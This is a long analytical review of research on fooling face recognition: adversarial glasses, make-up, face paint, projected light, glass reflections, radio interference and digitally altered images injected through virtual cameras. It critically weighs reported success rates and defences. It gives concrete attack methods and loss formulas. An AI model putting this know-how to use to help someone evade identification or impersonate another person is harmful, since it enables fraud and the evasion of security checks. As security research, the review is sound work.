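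Better design can weaken the trade-off. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes later glasses whose frames had more natural patterns, created by a generative model (a network trained to produce new images). A later study showed such frames to observers. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues relied only on their own judgement. They wrote that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with human subjects could measure it adequately.

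Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion about the same glasses. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, they say that printed patches on glasses and hats look abnormal and are likely to raise suspicion, though they did not test this with observers either. They also object that staff in many places ask people to take off hats and glasses before identification. Taking them off removes the attack even if staff have not recognised it.

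### Make-up

Staff are less likely to ask a traveller to wash their face. Guetta and colleagues therefore designed make-up to help people on a watch list avoid being identified. They used FaceNet to find the parts of a face that mattered most for recognition, then added digital make-up to those parts until the network no longer recognised the person. They used only conventional techniques, such as contouring and eyeshadow, and everyday colours. A make-up artist then copied the result onto the person's face.

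Ten men and ten women each walked three times along a corridor past two cameras connected to ArcFace. This was a black-box test because the researchers had not used ArcFace to design the make-up. When the participants wore no make-up, the system recognised them in an average of 47.57% of the frames in which it detected their faces. This fell to 33.73% with random make-up of at least similar intensity and to 1.22% with the adversarial make-up. The system was set to raise an alert only after seven frames, so recognition in about 1% of frames would rarely trigger one.

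The random make-up served as a control, and it shows that ordinary cosmetics caused some of the drop but choosing where to put them caused most of it. The low recognition rate without make-up shows that the corridor was a difficult setting. At a gate with good lighting and a cooperative subject, the same make-up might reduce recognition less.

Guetta and colleagues call the make-up inconspicuous, but they measured only how colourful it was in the digital images. The adversarial make-up was slightly less colourful by this measure than the random make-up. This does not show what a guard would think of the wearer. Half of the wearers were men, on whom visible eyeshadow or lipstick may attract more attention in some places.

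### Face paint

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) wanted a simple pattern that anyone could paint on their face to avoid being recognised in public. In most settings, they did not try to make the pattern look natural. They varied only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, looking for one pattern that would reduce the cosine similarity between anyone's painted face and an unpainted picture of the same person.

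They first tested the patterns on pictures of faces to which an image generator had added the paint. The best pattern reduced average accuracy across ten recognition networks to 26.2%. They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, covering different patterns, five poses and two distances. On these real faces, the same pattern reduced average accuracy only to 80.2%, compared with 99.5% without paint and 94.9% with a random pattern.

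So the optimised pattern had an effect beyond that of paint alone, but it was much smaller than in the simulation. Results for individual networks also varied widely around the average. Accuracy fell to 48.7% on one version of FaceNet but stayed at 95% or higher on two of the other networks. An attacker who does not know which network a camera uses therefore cannot predict how well the pattern will work.

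The photographs favoured recognition because the researchers took all the images of each person on one day, in consistent light, and adjusted the match thresholds to the unpainted photographs. The attack might work better outdoors or in a search through a very large gallery. Several volunteers also reported that Face ID did not unlock their phones while they wore an adversarial pattern. The researchers suggest that phones may use a strict threshold, but they did not count the failures or report a comparison with random paint.

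Anyone nearby would notice bold chevrons on a face. Borsukiewicz and colleagues accept that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity. They also tested a pattern with a restricted range of colours, which cut accuracy to 82.8%. They mention military uses, where camouflage paint is normal. Face paint that would get a traveller stopped at an airport might not stand out at a military parade or a protest.

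### A patch on a phone screen

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, used an ordinary phone instead of a printed object. In their attack, DiPA, an enrolled user holds the phone near their mouth while its screen shows a patch made for the user's face. The camera should still detect a face but fail to recognise the user.

The researchers had no access to the internals of the commercial camera they attacked and could not send it thousands of trial images. They designed each patch to work against three public recognition networks at once, because a pattern that misleads several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one.

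Five volunteers each tried five patches five times, giving 125 attempts per method. One version of DiPA succeeded in 48% of attempts, and another, which used the same smoothness measure as the 2016 glasses, succeeded in 56%. Three earlier attacks, also displayed on a phone, succeeded in 24% to 28%.

Leonenkova and colleagues present the screen as a way to avoid the smoothness requirement, since the patch doesn't have to be printed. Their results do not show that dropping the requirement helped. The smoother patches did better on the real camera and on two other recognition systems, although with only five volunteers, the difference of ten successful attempts on the camera could easily be chance.

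They also report that the system still recognised the user correctly when the phone showed a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. This suggests that the attack does not work just by covering the mouth, although they give no success rates for these controls.

The attack only stops the user from being recognised, so an intruder cannot use it to open a door. Phones are common, but people do not usually hold one beside the mouth with its lit screen facing a camera. The researchers did not test whether anyone would find this suspicious.

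### How the artefacts compare

The table summarises what attackers have tried to do with each artefact, how much they needed to know about the network and how researchers tested the artefact. The last column describes how each artefact looks and does not report measured rates of detection by staff.

| Artefact | Main goal | Knowledge of the network | Live testing | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
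| Printed glasses (2016) | Evasion and impersonation | White-box | Three wearers indoors | Thick, brightly patterned frames |
| Hat sticker | Evasion | Designed against ArcFace, a public network | Worn in front of a camera | A printed rectangle on the hat |
| Sticker on the nose or around the eyes | Evasion or impersonation | Designed against public networks | Some tests with cameras | A visible patch on the skin |
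| Natural make-up | Evasion | Black-box | 20 people in a corridor | Meant to look like everyday make-up |
| Painted stripes or chevrons | Evasion | Mostly black-box | 20 people photographed indoors | Obvious except where face paint is normal |
| Textured 3D mask | Misleading the matcher and PAD | Can transfer to unknown networks | Wearable once 3D-printed | A printed surface over the face |
| Near-infrared glasses | Preventing face detection | None | Small trials | Light invisible to the eye, but often bulky hardware |
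| Phone-screen patch | Evasion | Black-box | Five people at a commercial camera | A lit phone held near the mouth |

Most of these attacks aim at evasion, which is easier than impersonation because any wrong answer is enough. An impersonator has to move the embedding towards that of one particular person, and in the 2016 tests some targets were much harder to impersonate than others.

Near-infrared accessories emit light that is invisible to a guard but may show as a bright glare on a monitor. Sharif and colleagues describe earlier glasses that used such light to hide faces from detectors, and consider them neither inconspicuous nor deniable. More elaborate attacks use projectors or lamps to cast patterns onto the face.

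### Prints altered to mislead PAD

An attacker with a printed photograph of the target may not need any computation except to get past presentation attack detection (PAD). For that, they can try the same kind of optimisation that produced the glasses.

The attacker alters the photograph before printing it so that the PAD network gives it a higher "live" score, while keeping its embedding close enough to the target's for the matcher to accept it. The print therefore combines an ordinary copy of the target's face, which deceives the matcher, with an adversarial pattern that deceives the PAD network.

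A print gives the attacker more freedom than glasses do, because the attacker can alter the whole picture, including the background. But the alterations have to survive being printed and photographed again, and a change of one or two units per pixel probably would not. The attacker has to allow for the colour changes, blur and reflections that these steps add. The paper is also still flat, so a depth sensor could catch it.

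None of this makes the print less conspicuous to people than an ordinary one.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe AT3D, a method for designing textured, 3D-printed masks that can mislead both recognition and PAD. The masks need specialised printing and must fit the wearer precisely, and they too remain visible at the camera.

### Disguises designed without a network

Researchers who optimise a pattern usually assume that ordinary disguises will not work as well. For *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) instead asked six product designers what they would wear to avoid being recognised. The designers, who had no particular knowledge of the target networks, produced 120 ideas. The researchers tried 50 in the laboratory, found 19 that worked, and developed seven wearable disguises from these.

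Three were snoods, tubes of thin patterned fabric that the wearer pulls up over the face. The others were dusty safety goggles, glasses that shone light at the camera, a "halo" hat that flooded the face with white light, and a "rainbow" hat that cast moving colours on it.

In the first trial, 14 participants walked through a hall, along a corridor and up to a camera placed as if at an access gate. Recognition worked much better at the gate than in the other two places, so the researchers used the gate for a larger trial with 39 participants. This trial tested identification, because the software searched for each participant among all 39. The researchers ran the videos through 54 configurations of open-source software in 2023 and tried newer networks in 2024. They also added 3,000 strangers' faces to the gallery to make the search more realistic.

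The table shows how often the software identified the 22 white participants correctly. The first column of results uses the best configuration for each disguise, which favours the software. The other two columns use a single newer network, QMagFace.

| Disguise | Best 2023 configuration | QMagFace, 39 faces in the gallery | QMagFace, 3,000 faces added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
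| Snood with lines | 18% | 62% | 20% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 68% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 50% | 24% |
| Halo hat, switched on | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| Light-emitting glasses, switched on | 59% | 55% | 57% |
| Rainbow hat, switched on | 68% | 57% | 65% |

With a gallery of only 39 people, the newer network identified snood wearers much more often. Most of that improvement disappeared when the gallery also contained thousands of others, although undisguised participants remained easy to identify. A disguise that fails in a small office might therefore still work against a large watch list.

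The lights on the rainbow hat may have done little to prevent identification. In the 2023 results for white participants, the best configuration identified 64% of people wearing the hat with its lights off and 68% with them on. The hat itself, or chance, could explain most of the drop in identification.

The halo hat's effect seemed to vary with skin colour. Petrelli and colleagues say that its light made Black participants easier to recognise, but in their best 2023 results, accuracy for the eight Black participants fell from 88% without a disguise to 75% with the hat switched on, a difference of one person. A safer conclusion is that the hat hid Black participants less effectively than white participants.

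The study also gives some evidence that computed patterns work better than ones designed by hand. In the laboratory, most of the designers' make-up failed, as did a mask printed with a nose and mouth, although other researchers had reported success with computed versions of both. This fits the weak effects of random make-up and random face paint in the other experiments. However, one geometric make-up design worked. The snoods and goggles also worked without optimisation, probably because they covered or obscured the eyes and the bridge of the nose. An attacker who does not mind being noticed may therefore not need an adversarial pattern.

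Petrelli and colleagues wanted disguises that people could wear in the street without raising alarm, but they did not measure observers' reactions. They briefly interviewed the wearers about their attitudes to face recognition but did not report the answers. The goggles were meant to let someone dressed as a maintenance worker walk past unnoticed. That may work in the street, but an officer at a gate could ask the person to take them off.

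## Attacks through projected light, reflections and sensor interference

An attacker can also mislead face recognition with a bare face, by changing the light that reaches the camera or by disturbing the camera's electronics. These attacks need equipment nearby, which may be easier to notice than anything about the attacker's face.

The table shows what a guard at the scene and a colleague watching the camera feed would probably see, based on how the attacks work rather than on tests with observers.

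| Attack | Equipment | View at the scene | View on the camera feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible projection | A projector aimed at the face | Coloured light on the face, and the projector | Coloured patches on the face |
| Fast flicker | A rapidly switching lamp or projector | Light that looks steady | Patches or stripes on the face |
| Infrared light | Small lamps, often in a hat | An ordinary face | Bright spots, if the camera registers infrared |
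| Reflection | A pane of glass and a bright screen | An ordinary face behind a pane of glass | Two faces blended together |
| Electromagnetic interference | A signal generator, an amplifier and a copper loop around the camera | An ordinary face, and the loop | Moving coloured lines |

### Projecting a pattern onto the face

In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) tested visible projection with a webcam and an ordinary projector. The attacker photographs their own face and finds a picture of the target. Software then calculates a light pattern that should move the attacker's face embedding towards the target's. Sharif and colleagues designed their glasses in much the same way. A projector can only add light, so it cannot darken the skin as ink or make-up can.

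The pattern has to fall on the right part of the face in the right colours. The researchers lined it up using facial landmarks, and corrected the colours by projecting known ones onto a white surface and photographing them.

The pattern must also keep working when the head moves. One way to achieve this is to add up the loss over many shifted, turned and resized copies of the attacker's photograph, but this takes time. Nguyen and colleagues instead blended the copies into one average picture:

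x_avg = w₀ · x + Σ wᵢ · Tᵢ(x)

Here *x* is the original photograph, each *Tᵢ(x)* is an altered copy, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The software calculates the loss only for the average picture and the original, so the attacker can quickly prepare a pattern for a new target. But a pattern that works on the average picture may fail in some poses.

In one test, 25 people tried to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson, at a threshold with a false accept rate of 0.01%. In white-box tests on the public networks FaceNet and SphereFace, 23 succeeded against FaceNet and 21 against SphereFace. Patterns designed on FaceNet also worked for 15 of the 25 in a black-box test on a commercial system. In a separate evasion test, all ten participants evaded both public networks and seven evaded the commercial system.

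Each attempt lasted about 30 seconds, and an impersonation apparently counted as a success if a single frame matched. If the software compared ten frames a second and the comparisons were independent, an ordinary stranger would have about a 3% chance of matching at least once. Repeated comparisons therefore cannot explain the 60% success rate, but a gate that takes a single picture would probably stop more of these attempts.

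Even in a room with fixed lighting, the attack failed when other light overpowered the projector, the pattern was out of focus or the person turned too far. Light over most of the face could also prevent the system from detecting a face. Nguyen and colleagues did not test PAD, but they suspected that methods built for prints and masks would work poorly under changing light.

Later researchers tried to preserve more of the calculated pattern in the camera's picture. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* that similarity scores fell by an average of 14% from digital to physical tests. At that rate, a digital score of 0.40 would fall to about 0.34, which passes one of the ArcFace thresholds in Deb's papers (0.28) but not the other (0.36).

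*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that a projector has an advantage against PAD because it does not cover the face as a mask does. This is plausible for checks of depth and movement, since the face is real and can blink or turn on request. Texture checks might still detect the projected pattern, and the added light could disturb a pulse measurement.

The ProjAttacker pattern includes eyes, eyebrows and a nose, which the attacker lines up with their own. *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software predicts the colours the camera will record. The software combines the projector's light with sunlight, allows for how much of each wavelength skin reflects, and simulates the camera's image processing. The predictions may be less accurate for other people, because the reflectance data describe Asian skin, or under indoor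 lamps, because the calculation uses sunlight.

Liu and colleagues also showed 30 people pictures of their attack, an adversarial patch and a 3D mask, and asked which was the stealthiest. The participants had already learned about physical adversarial attacks. Their choices rank the three attacks but don't show how often a guard would notice any of them.

A pattern that blends in from the camera's position may look odd from the side, where a guard might stand. *VIPA* (2026), which concerns projector attacks on object recognition rather than face recognition, notes that earlier stealthy methods account for only one fixed view.

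Some attackers use flicker to hide the light from people at the scene. Wang and colleagues describe a method that alternates projected frames so quickly that the eye blends them and barely sees the pattern, while a camera can still record it. Another method, which works only for evasion, switches a lamp on and off very fast. Many cameras read their sensors one row at a time, so the flicker appears as stripes across the picture. With either method, someone watching the monitor is more likely than a guard at the scene to notice something wrong.

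Projected light can also distort depth measurements. A structured-light scanner projects stripes onto a face and calculates its shape from how they bend. In one of the attacks described in *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), a second projector adds light that makes the scanner misread the stripes and place parts of the face at the wrong depth. The paper reports average success rates of 47% for impersonation and 95% for evasion.

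Li and colleagues captured faces from about 1.5 metres with a scanner they built from home projectors and an industrial camera, and their networks matched each face to fixed lists of people. The results are therefore little evidence of whether the attack would unlock a phone. Li and colleagues think people would notice earlier light attacks. Extra stripes might be harder to notice on a face already covered in the scanner's own stripes.

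### Infrared light and the effect of filters

Wang and colleagues describe an attack that uses small infrared lamps on a hat, instead of visible light, to put spots of light on the wearer's face. The attacker can disrupt the system's search for facial landmarks or change the embedding by adjusting the position, size and brightness of the spots. Most infrared attacks suit evasion better than impersonation, because a few spots of light cannot easily reproduce the shape of another person's features.

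Wang and colleagues conclude that infrared and projected light are less practical than glasses, stickers and make-up. They point out that many cameras now filter out infrared, that newer recognition systems tolerate changes in lighting better, and that the equipment is costly and hard to set up. Bright infrared light could also harm people's eyes.

Filters are a good defence against infrared attacks on an ordinary colour camera, but they cannot block visible projected light without blocking the picture as well. A system that uses near-infrared light for PAD has to let some infrared through, so it may remain exposed.

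There is weaker evidence that newer systems resist these attacks because they handle lighting better. Wang and colleagues cite no measurements for this explanation, and a network that works well despite shadows and lamps may still be vulnerable to a pattern designed to mislead it. In the trials by Petrelli and colleagues, the white light of the halo hat hid white participants from a newer network at least as well as from the older ones.

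The equipment has become more portable since Nguyen's experiments, but the failures in that study support Wang and colleagues' point about set-up. An attacker can often control the lighting and rehearse at their own front door or in a remote identity check, but may not be able to do so at a border gate.

### Reflecting another face into the camera

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, adapted Pepper's Ghost, a nineteenth-century theatre illusion. They placed a pane of glass at about 45 degrees between a phone camera and a face, and laid a tablet showing the target's face flat on the table. The camera recorded the first face through the glass, with a reflection of the target's face on top of it:

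captured image = (1 − R) × real face + R × reflected face

*R* is the share of light that the glass reflects. The researchers estimated it at about 9% for a pane, which has two surfaces. Their formulas give about 5% for a single surface.

If the same point has a brightness of 100 on both faces, the real face contributes 91 to the picture and the reflection contributes 9. The reflected face has to be ten times as bright to contribute about as much as the real one, because 9 × 10 = 90. The researchers tested brightness ratios from one to ten by keeping the tablet at full brightness and dimming the other face.

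The "real" faces were photographs of 100 people on a laptop screen, so the researchers could dim them. They took 8,482 frames from videos of these photographs with the ghost at different strengths. They argue that tests with live people would not change their conclusions, because the matchers recognised the laptop pictures well without a ghost and PAD rarely rejected them.

This is a poor argument for the PAD results because a photograph on a laptop is itself a presentation attack, which PAD should have rejected. The table shows how many frames three PAD models accepted as live when set to reject 1% of genuine attempts.

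| PAD model | Laptop picture alone | Laptop picture with full-strength ghost |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.25% | 94.50% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.75% | 79.50% |
| DeepFace | 95.00% | 89.25% |

All three models failed to detect the screen before the researchers added a ghost, and two of them rejected more frames afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that these models are bad at detecting laptop screens, but it cannot show whether a PAD system that does detect screens would detect a reflection over a live face.

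Using photographs matters less for matching, since four of the five matchers recognised the person in every clean laptop picture. A live attacker would still have to keep their moving face lined up with the reflection. Room lighting would also matter. As a rough estimate, a face in a well-lit office has a brightness of about 60 nits, while the tablet's reported maximum is 1,000. In direct sunlight the face could exceed 5,000 nits, and the ghost would almost disappear.

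Fitzsimmons and Czajka give an overall success rate of up to 32.75%, for ArcFace at a false accept rate of 5%, which they call the false match rate (FMR). Most of those successes were matches to a third person whose face was in neither picture:

| Matcher | Matched the target, FMR 5% | Matched the target, FMR 1% | Matched a third person, FMR 5% | Matched a third person, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
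| MagFace | 0.47% | 0% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% | 0% | 0% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% | 20.35% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0% | 25.34% | 13.46% |

In verification, an attacker gains nothing by resembling a third person, so only matches to the target matter. Both thresholds are also lenient. An FMR of 1% lets through a hundred times as many strangers as the rate in Nguyen's experiments did. But the percentages average over weak and strong ghosts, and an attacker needs the system to accept only one frame. At an FMR of 1%, buffalo_l accepted at least one frame as the target in 27 of the 100 videos.

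The ghost worked better for hiding people than for impersonating them. At a false match rate of 5%, the four matchers that had recognised everyone in the clean pictures recognised them in only 56% to 62% of frames from the attack videos. Four detectors designed for morphs missed 16% to 61% of the attack frames when set to reject 3% of genuine pictures.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka say that the attacker would look fairly normal to a person, or blurry, or obscured by a reflection, though they did not test this with observers. They also say that the equipment could fit in a briefcase, but the attacker has to set up the glass and the screen in front of the camera, which would be hard to do unnoticed at a staffed gate. A guard standing to the side might not see the reflection, so the equipment would be the only visible sign of an attack. At an unattended door, the first person to see the blended face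 might be someone reviewing the recording.

### Disturbing the camera's electronics

The same two researchers used radio equipment in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*. They held a loop of copper wire, 9 centimetres across, within 3 centimetres of an unmodified Samsung phone and sent a signal through it. The field probably disturbed the timing of the camera's sensor readout, and coloured vertical lines moved across the picture. The equipment, including the phone, cost about $3,400, but the researchers estimate that cheaper versions would reduce the total to about $400.

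They again used photographs on a laptop, this time of 50 people, and recorded an eight-second video of each with and without interference. They measured the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that fail to match, at an FMR of 0.1%. With interference, this rate rose from 0.66% to 100% for a matcher based on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. It rose from 0% to 22% for VeriLook, a commercial product, which failed on every frame for 11 of the 50 people. For three other matchers the rate rose by only two or three percentage points, and buffalo_l and antelopev2 made no errors.

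The researchers recommend networks trained with the ArcFace method, which both of the unaffected matchers use. GhostFaceNet also uses it, but its performance dropped slightly, which the researchers attribute to its much smaller size.

These figures do not directly measure verification, because the researchers compared disturbed frames from the same video with one another. A phone or gate would compare a disturbed frame with a clean stored reference, which could produce more errors. The threshold is also uncertain. The researchers set it using 1,225 comparisons between different people, so a rate of 0.1% corresponds to about one comparison.

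In the researchers' results, interference mainly stopped matchers from recognising the right person, which would keep a phone locked. Some disturbed pictures did match other people, but the attacker could not choose whom. The researchers suggest using interference to unlock another person's phone, but it is of little use for this when the phone stores only one or two faces. The attack is better suited to evading a surveillance camera or preventing someone else from logging in.

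Fitzsimmons and Czajka say that the interference they study is not a presentation attack as ISO/IEC defines it. The attacker disturbs the hardware that turns light into an image, rather than showing the camera something deceptive. ISO/IEC's proposal on injection attacks does not fit well either, because the interference acts on the sensor rather than after it. The researchers still suggest adding radio attacks to future versions of the presentation attack standard, so that laboratories would test for them.

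The researchers describe the lines as subtle to human observers but did not test this with any. Someone watching the feed might notice the lines and take them for a camera fault. A guard would see nothing unusual about the person's face but could notice a wire loop around the camera. The researchers advise the public, for safety, to stay at least 2.1 feet (about 64 centimetres) from the loop, which is farther than many people hold a phone from their face. They mention remote control as one way to keep whoever operates the loop at a distance. If someone had hidden the loop around a fixed camera, an accomplice could switch it on while the person being checked looked at the lens.

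## Altered images injected into the system

An attacker who can insert an image between the camera and the recognition network does not need glasses, make-up or a projector. The image reaches the network almost exactly as the attacker prepared it, so changes too small to survive printing can still work. The attacker may insert a photograph with such changes, an ordinary recording of the target, or a deepfake, which uses a neural network to imitate a real person's face.

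### How AdvFaces alters a photograph

AdvFaces, which Deb and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses three neural networks. A generator takes a photograph *x* and calculates a mask, *G(x)*, of small pixel changes. Adding the mask to the photograph gives the adversarial image, *x + G(x)*. A discriminator classifies photographs as altered or untouched, and a matcher, FaceNet, scores how alike two faces are.

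During training, the generator learns to make this total as small as possible:

L = L_GAN + λᵢ · L_identity + λₚ · L_perturbation

The GAN loss keeps the picture realistic:

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

*D* is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a photograph is untouched, and *E* is the average over the training photographs. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this loss by distinguishing altered photographs from untouched ones, and adjusts the generator to reduce it by producing altered photographs that the discriminator scores as untouched.

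The identity loss depends on what the attacker wants. If *F* is the cosine similarity between two faces' embeddings and *y* is a photograph of the target, then:

for evasion: L_identity = E[F(x, x + G(x))]

for impersonation: L_identity = E[1 − F(y, x + G(x))]

Evasion makes the altered photograph match the attacker's own face less closely, and impersonation makes it match the target's more closely. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the formulas for the two attacks.

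The perturbation loss limits the size of the mask:

L_perturbation = E[max(ε, ‖G(x)‖)]

Here ‖G(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shrinking the mask below ε does not lower the generator's loss, so ε is more like the size a mask can reach without penalty than the minimum size Deb and colleagues describe. They set ε to 3 for evasion and 8 for impersonation. Spread evenly over the picture, a mask of size 8 would change each colour value by about 7 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and a mask of size 3 would change each by about 3.

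The weights λᵢ and λₚ were 10 and 1, so a change in the identity loss counted ten times as much as an equal change in the perturbation loss. If a mask of size 10 gives a similarity of 0.1 to the target, the identity loss adds 10 × 0.9 = 9 to the total and the perturbation loss adds 10. Raising the similarity to 0.3 would cut the total by 2, and so would shrinking the mask to 8.

Deb and colleagues trained the generator on 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. The generator learned to concentrate its changes around the eyebrows, eyes and nose. Once trained, it alters a new photograph in about a hundredth of a second.

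### Evasion worked much better than impersonation

The researchers tested the altered photographs on five matchers, each with its threshold set to give a false accept rate of 0.1%. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the attack succeeded.

| Matcher | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (used in training) | 99.67% | 20.85% |
| SphereFace | 97.22% | 20.19% |
| ArcFace | 64.53% | 24.30% |
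| Commercial product A | 82.98% | 20.75% |
| Commercial product B | 60.71% | 19.85% |

The FaceNet figures come from a white-box test. In the abstract of the 2020 conference version, Deb and colleagues report 97.22% for evasion and 24.30% for impersonation as the highest rates on the four black-box matchers. The two commercial products resisted evasion better than SphereFace did, but neither resisted it well.

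The impersonation rate of AdvFaces barely changed from one matcher to another. An older attack based on gradient descent matched the target in 76.79% of comparisons on FaceNet but only 1.76% on product A. AdvFaces therefore did much worse than the older attack on FaceNet, which the attacker had access to, but much better on product A, which the attacker had no access to.

The rate of about 20% is an average that Deb and colleagues took over many pairs of faces, with ten randomly chosen targets. Some attackers may resemble a target enough to succeed almost every time, while others may never succeed, so the rate does not mean that any given attacker can expect to succeed on the fifth try.

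### Transfer to newer matchers and commercial services

Later attacks have transferred much better. In *AdvFaceGAN*, Huang (2025) kept the basic design of AdvFaces but trained the generator against several recognition networks at once. On MobileFace, a network left out of the training, impersonation succeeded in 69% of comparisons when the generator was trained against FaceNet alone. Adding three networks trained with different loss functions raised this to 91%.

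Huang also sent photographs altered by AdvFaceGAN and by a retrained copy of AdvFaces to the face comparison services of Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business), Tencent and Face++. The table shows how often each service matched the photographs to the target at two of its recommended thresholds.

| Service | AdvFaceGAN, false accept rate 0.1% | AdvFaceGAN, 0.01% | AdvFaces, 0.1% | AdvFaces, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
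| Aliyun | 93.5% | 79.3% | 45.6% | 21.6% |
| Tencent | 88.2% | 76.5% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| Face++ | 95.3% | 89.8% | 79.9% | 60.0% |

Even AdvFaces did far better here than in 2019, but Huang used different products, a different copy of FaceNet and a small test set of 10 source faces and 100 targets, so the increase does not show that commercial matchers have become weaker. The paper is also inconsistent about AdvFaces' success rate on MobileFace, which is 95.6% in one table and 89.1% in another. The gap between the two methods on the commercial services is much larger than this discrepancy, and a stricter threshold clearly helped against both methods.

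Another recent method, SiblingAttack, slightly outperformed AdvFaceGAN on all three services. But its pictures had a structural similarity to the originals of only about 0.6, compared with 0.94 for AdvFaceGAN. Huang considers SiblingAttack's alterations easy to see, but did not ask observers to judge the pictures.

Simple defences can reduce the transfer of attacks from one network to another. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams built recognition networks to withstand altered images. The organisers calculated the alterations on a public ArcFace network, then tested them on the teams' entries. The winning team blurred each picture before recognition to remove fine changes. This worked well against the SI-FGSM attack, which succeeded in 14% of evasion attempts and 6% of impersonation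 attempts. PI-FGSM, which concentrates its changes in small patches, succeeded in 41% of evasion attempts and 20% of impersonation attempts.

Blurring did little to counter cruder damage to the image. A grid of black lines drawn over the face prevented recognition in 71% of attempts, and corrupting the most significant bits of the pixel values prevented it in 82%. A reviewer would probably notice either change.

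The entries were academic projects, and even the winner had an equal error rate of about 4% on unaltered pictures. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false accept and false reject rates are the same. Good commercial matchers make far fewer mistakes, so these results are a poor guide to how they would perform.

### What the attacker still has to do

How hard it is to get an altered picture into the system depends on who controls the camera.

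In a remote identity check, the attacker usually controls the phone or computer. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that use a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. The attacker can play a prepared picture or video of the target through it and adjust the picture during the check, for example by enlarging the face. Or the attacker can sit in front of a real camera while software replaces their face with the target's.

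At a gate or a door, the camera belongs to the operator, so an attacker who wants to inject a picture needs access to the cable, the network or the computer behind the camera. Getting that access may be harder than producing the picture. Some online services instead ask the user to upload a photograph, so the attacker only has to choose a file.

Many remote checks also require a live session, and AdvFaces produces still pictures. An attacker could try to alter every frame of a live video of themselves. The generator takes a hundredth of a second per picture, which would be fast enough on similar hardware. But Deb and colleagues did not test video, and compression might remove some of the small changes. The attacker would also have to face the camera and follow instructions while running extra software, which is the active participation that Deb and colleagues claim adversarial faces do not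 require.

### When a subtle change helps

An attacker who can inject images usually has little reason to use an adversarial image to impersonate someone. Calculating the mask requires a photograph of the target, and the attacker could inject that photograph instead. The matcher should nearly always accept the photograph because it shows the right face, whereas Huang's adversarial images failed in about 5% to 12% of comparisons at a false accept rate of 0.1%. A liveness check may reject a still image of either kind.

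| Injected material | Face that a reviewer sees | Response to a request to move |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of the target | The target's | Only movements already in the recording |
| Live face swap | An imitation of the target's | Copies the attacker's movements |
| Adversarial still image | The attacker's | None |
| Adversarially altered live video | The attacker's | The attacker's own movements |

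Whether the subtle change is useful depends on whose face the reviewer expects. If an attacker tries to open a bank account with a stolen passport, a reviewer on the bank's staff may compare the captured picture with the passport photograph. A good deepfake of the passport's owner could pass, but an adversarial image would still show the attacker, so the reviewer could reject it even without noticing the alteration.

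At a staffed gate, an officer may be able to see both the traveller and the captured picture. If the attacker injects a picture of somebody else, the officer may notice that it does not show the traveller. An adversarial image of the traveller avoids this problem, but the officer could still discover the fraud by comparing the traveller with the passport photograph.

A subtle change can also help with evasion. Someone whom a service has banned might apply again with their own documents and a slightly altered picture, hoping that the software will not match their face to the old account. A deepfake of a stranger would not work, because staff would expect the picture to look like the applicant. But the alteration might also stop the software from matching the picture to the applicant's documents, which would end the application.

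The advantage is clearest when a photograph becomes the stored reference, because staff may inspect it at enrolment and the system will use it later.

### Protecting the path from the camera

A service can defend against all of these pictures by accepting only pictures that a real camera captured. In a trusted capture system, protected hardware in the camera or phone signs each picture with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. If anyone changes a pixel after signing, the check fails, so the server does not need to recognise the change as an adversarial mask or a deepfake. The server should also send a new random number for the device to include in each signature, or an attacker could resubmit an old signed picture.

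A valid signature does not prove that a live person was in front of the camera, because the attacker can still point the camera at a screen. That is a presentation attack rather than an injection, and PAD may catch it. The hardware also has to sign the picture before any software under the attacker's control can alter it.

Device integrity checks look for signs that someone has modified the operating system or the app. They help when the service has its own app on a modern phone. A website has less control, because it receives video through a browser on whatever device the user has.

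Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity verification company Verigram developed a way for websites to detect virtual cameras. The site asks the camera to change its picture size and frame rate several times, then measures how long each change takes and checks whether it happened. A physical camera often needs time to adjust its hardware, while a virtual one makes the change in software. In one example, a real camera took more than 90 units of time (presumably milliseconds) for four of six changes, while OBS Studio, a common virtual camera program, never took more than 1.6.

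The researchers trained three models on data from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. All three had an AUC above 0.9, so each ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random genuine session over 90% of the time. AUC does not measure how many honest customers a bank would have to refuse to stop most attacks.

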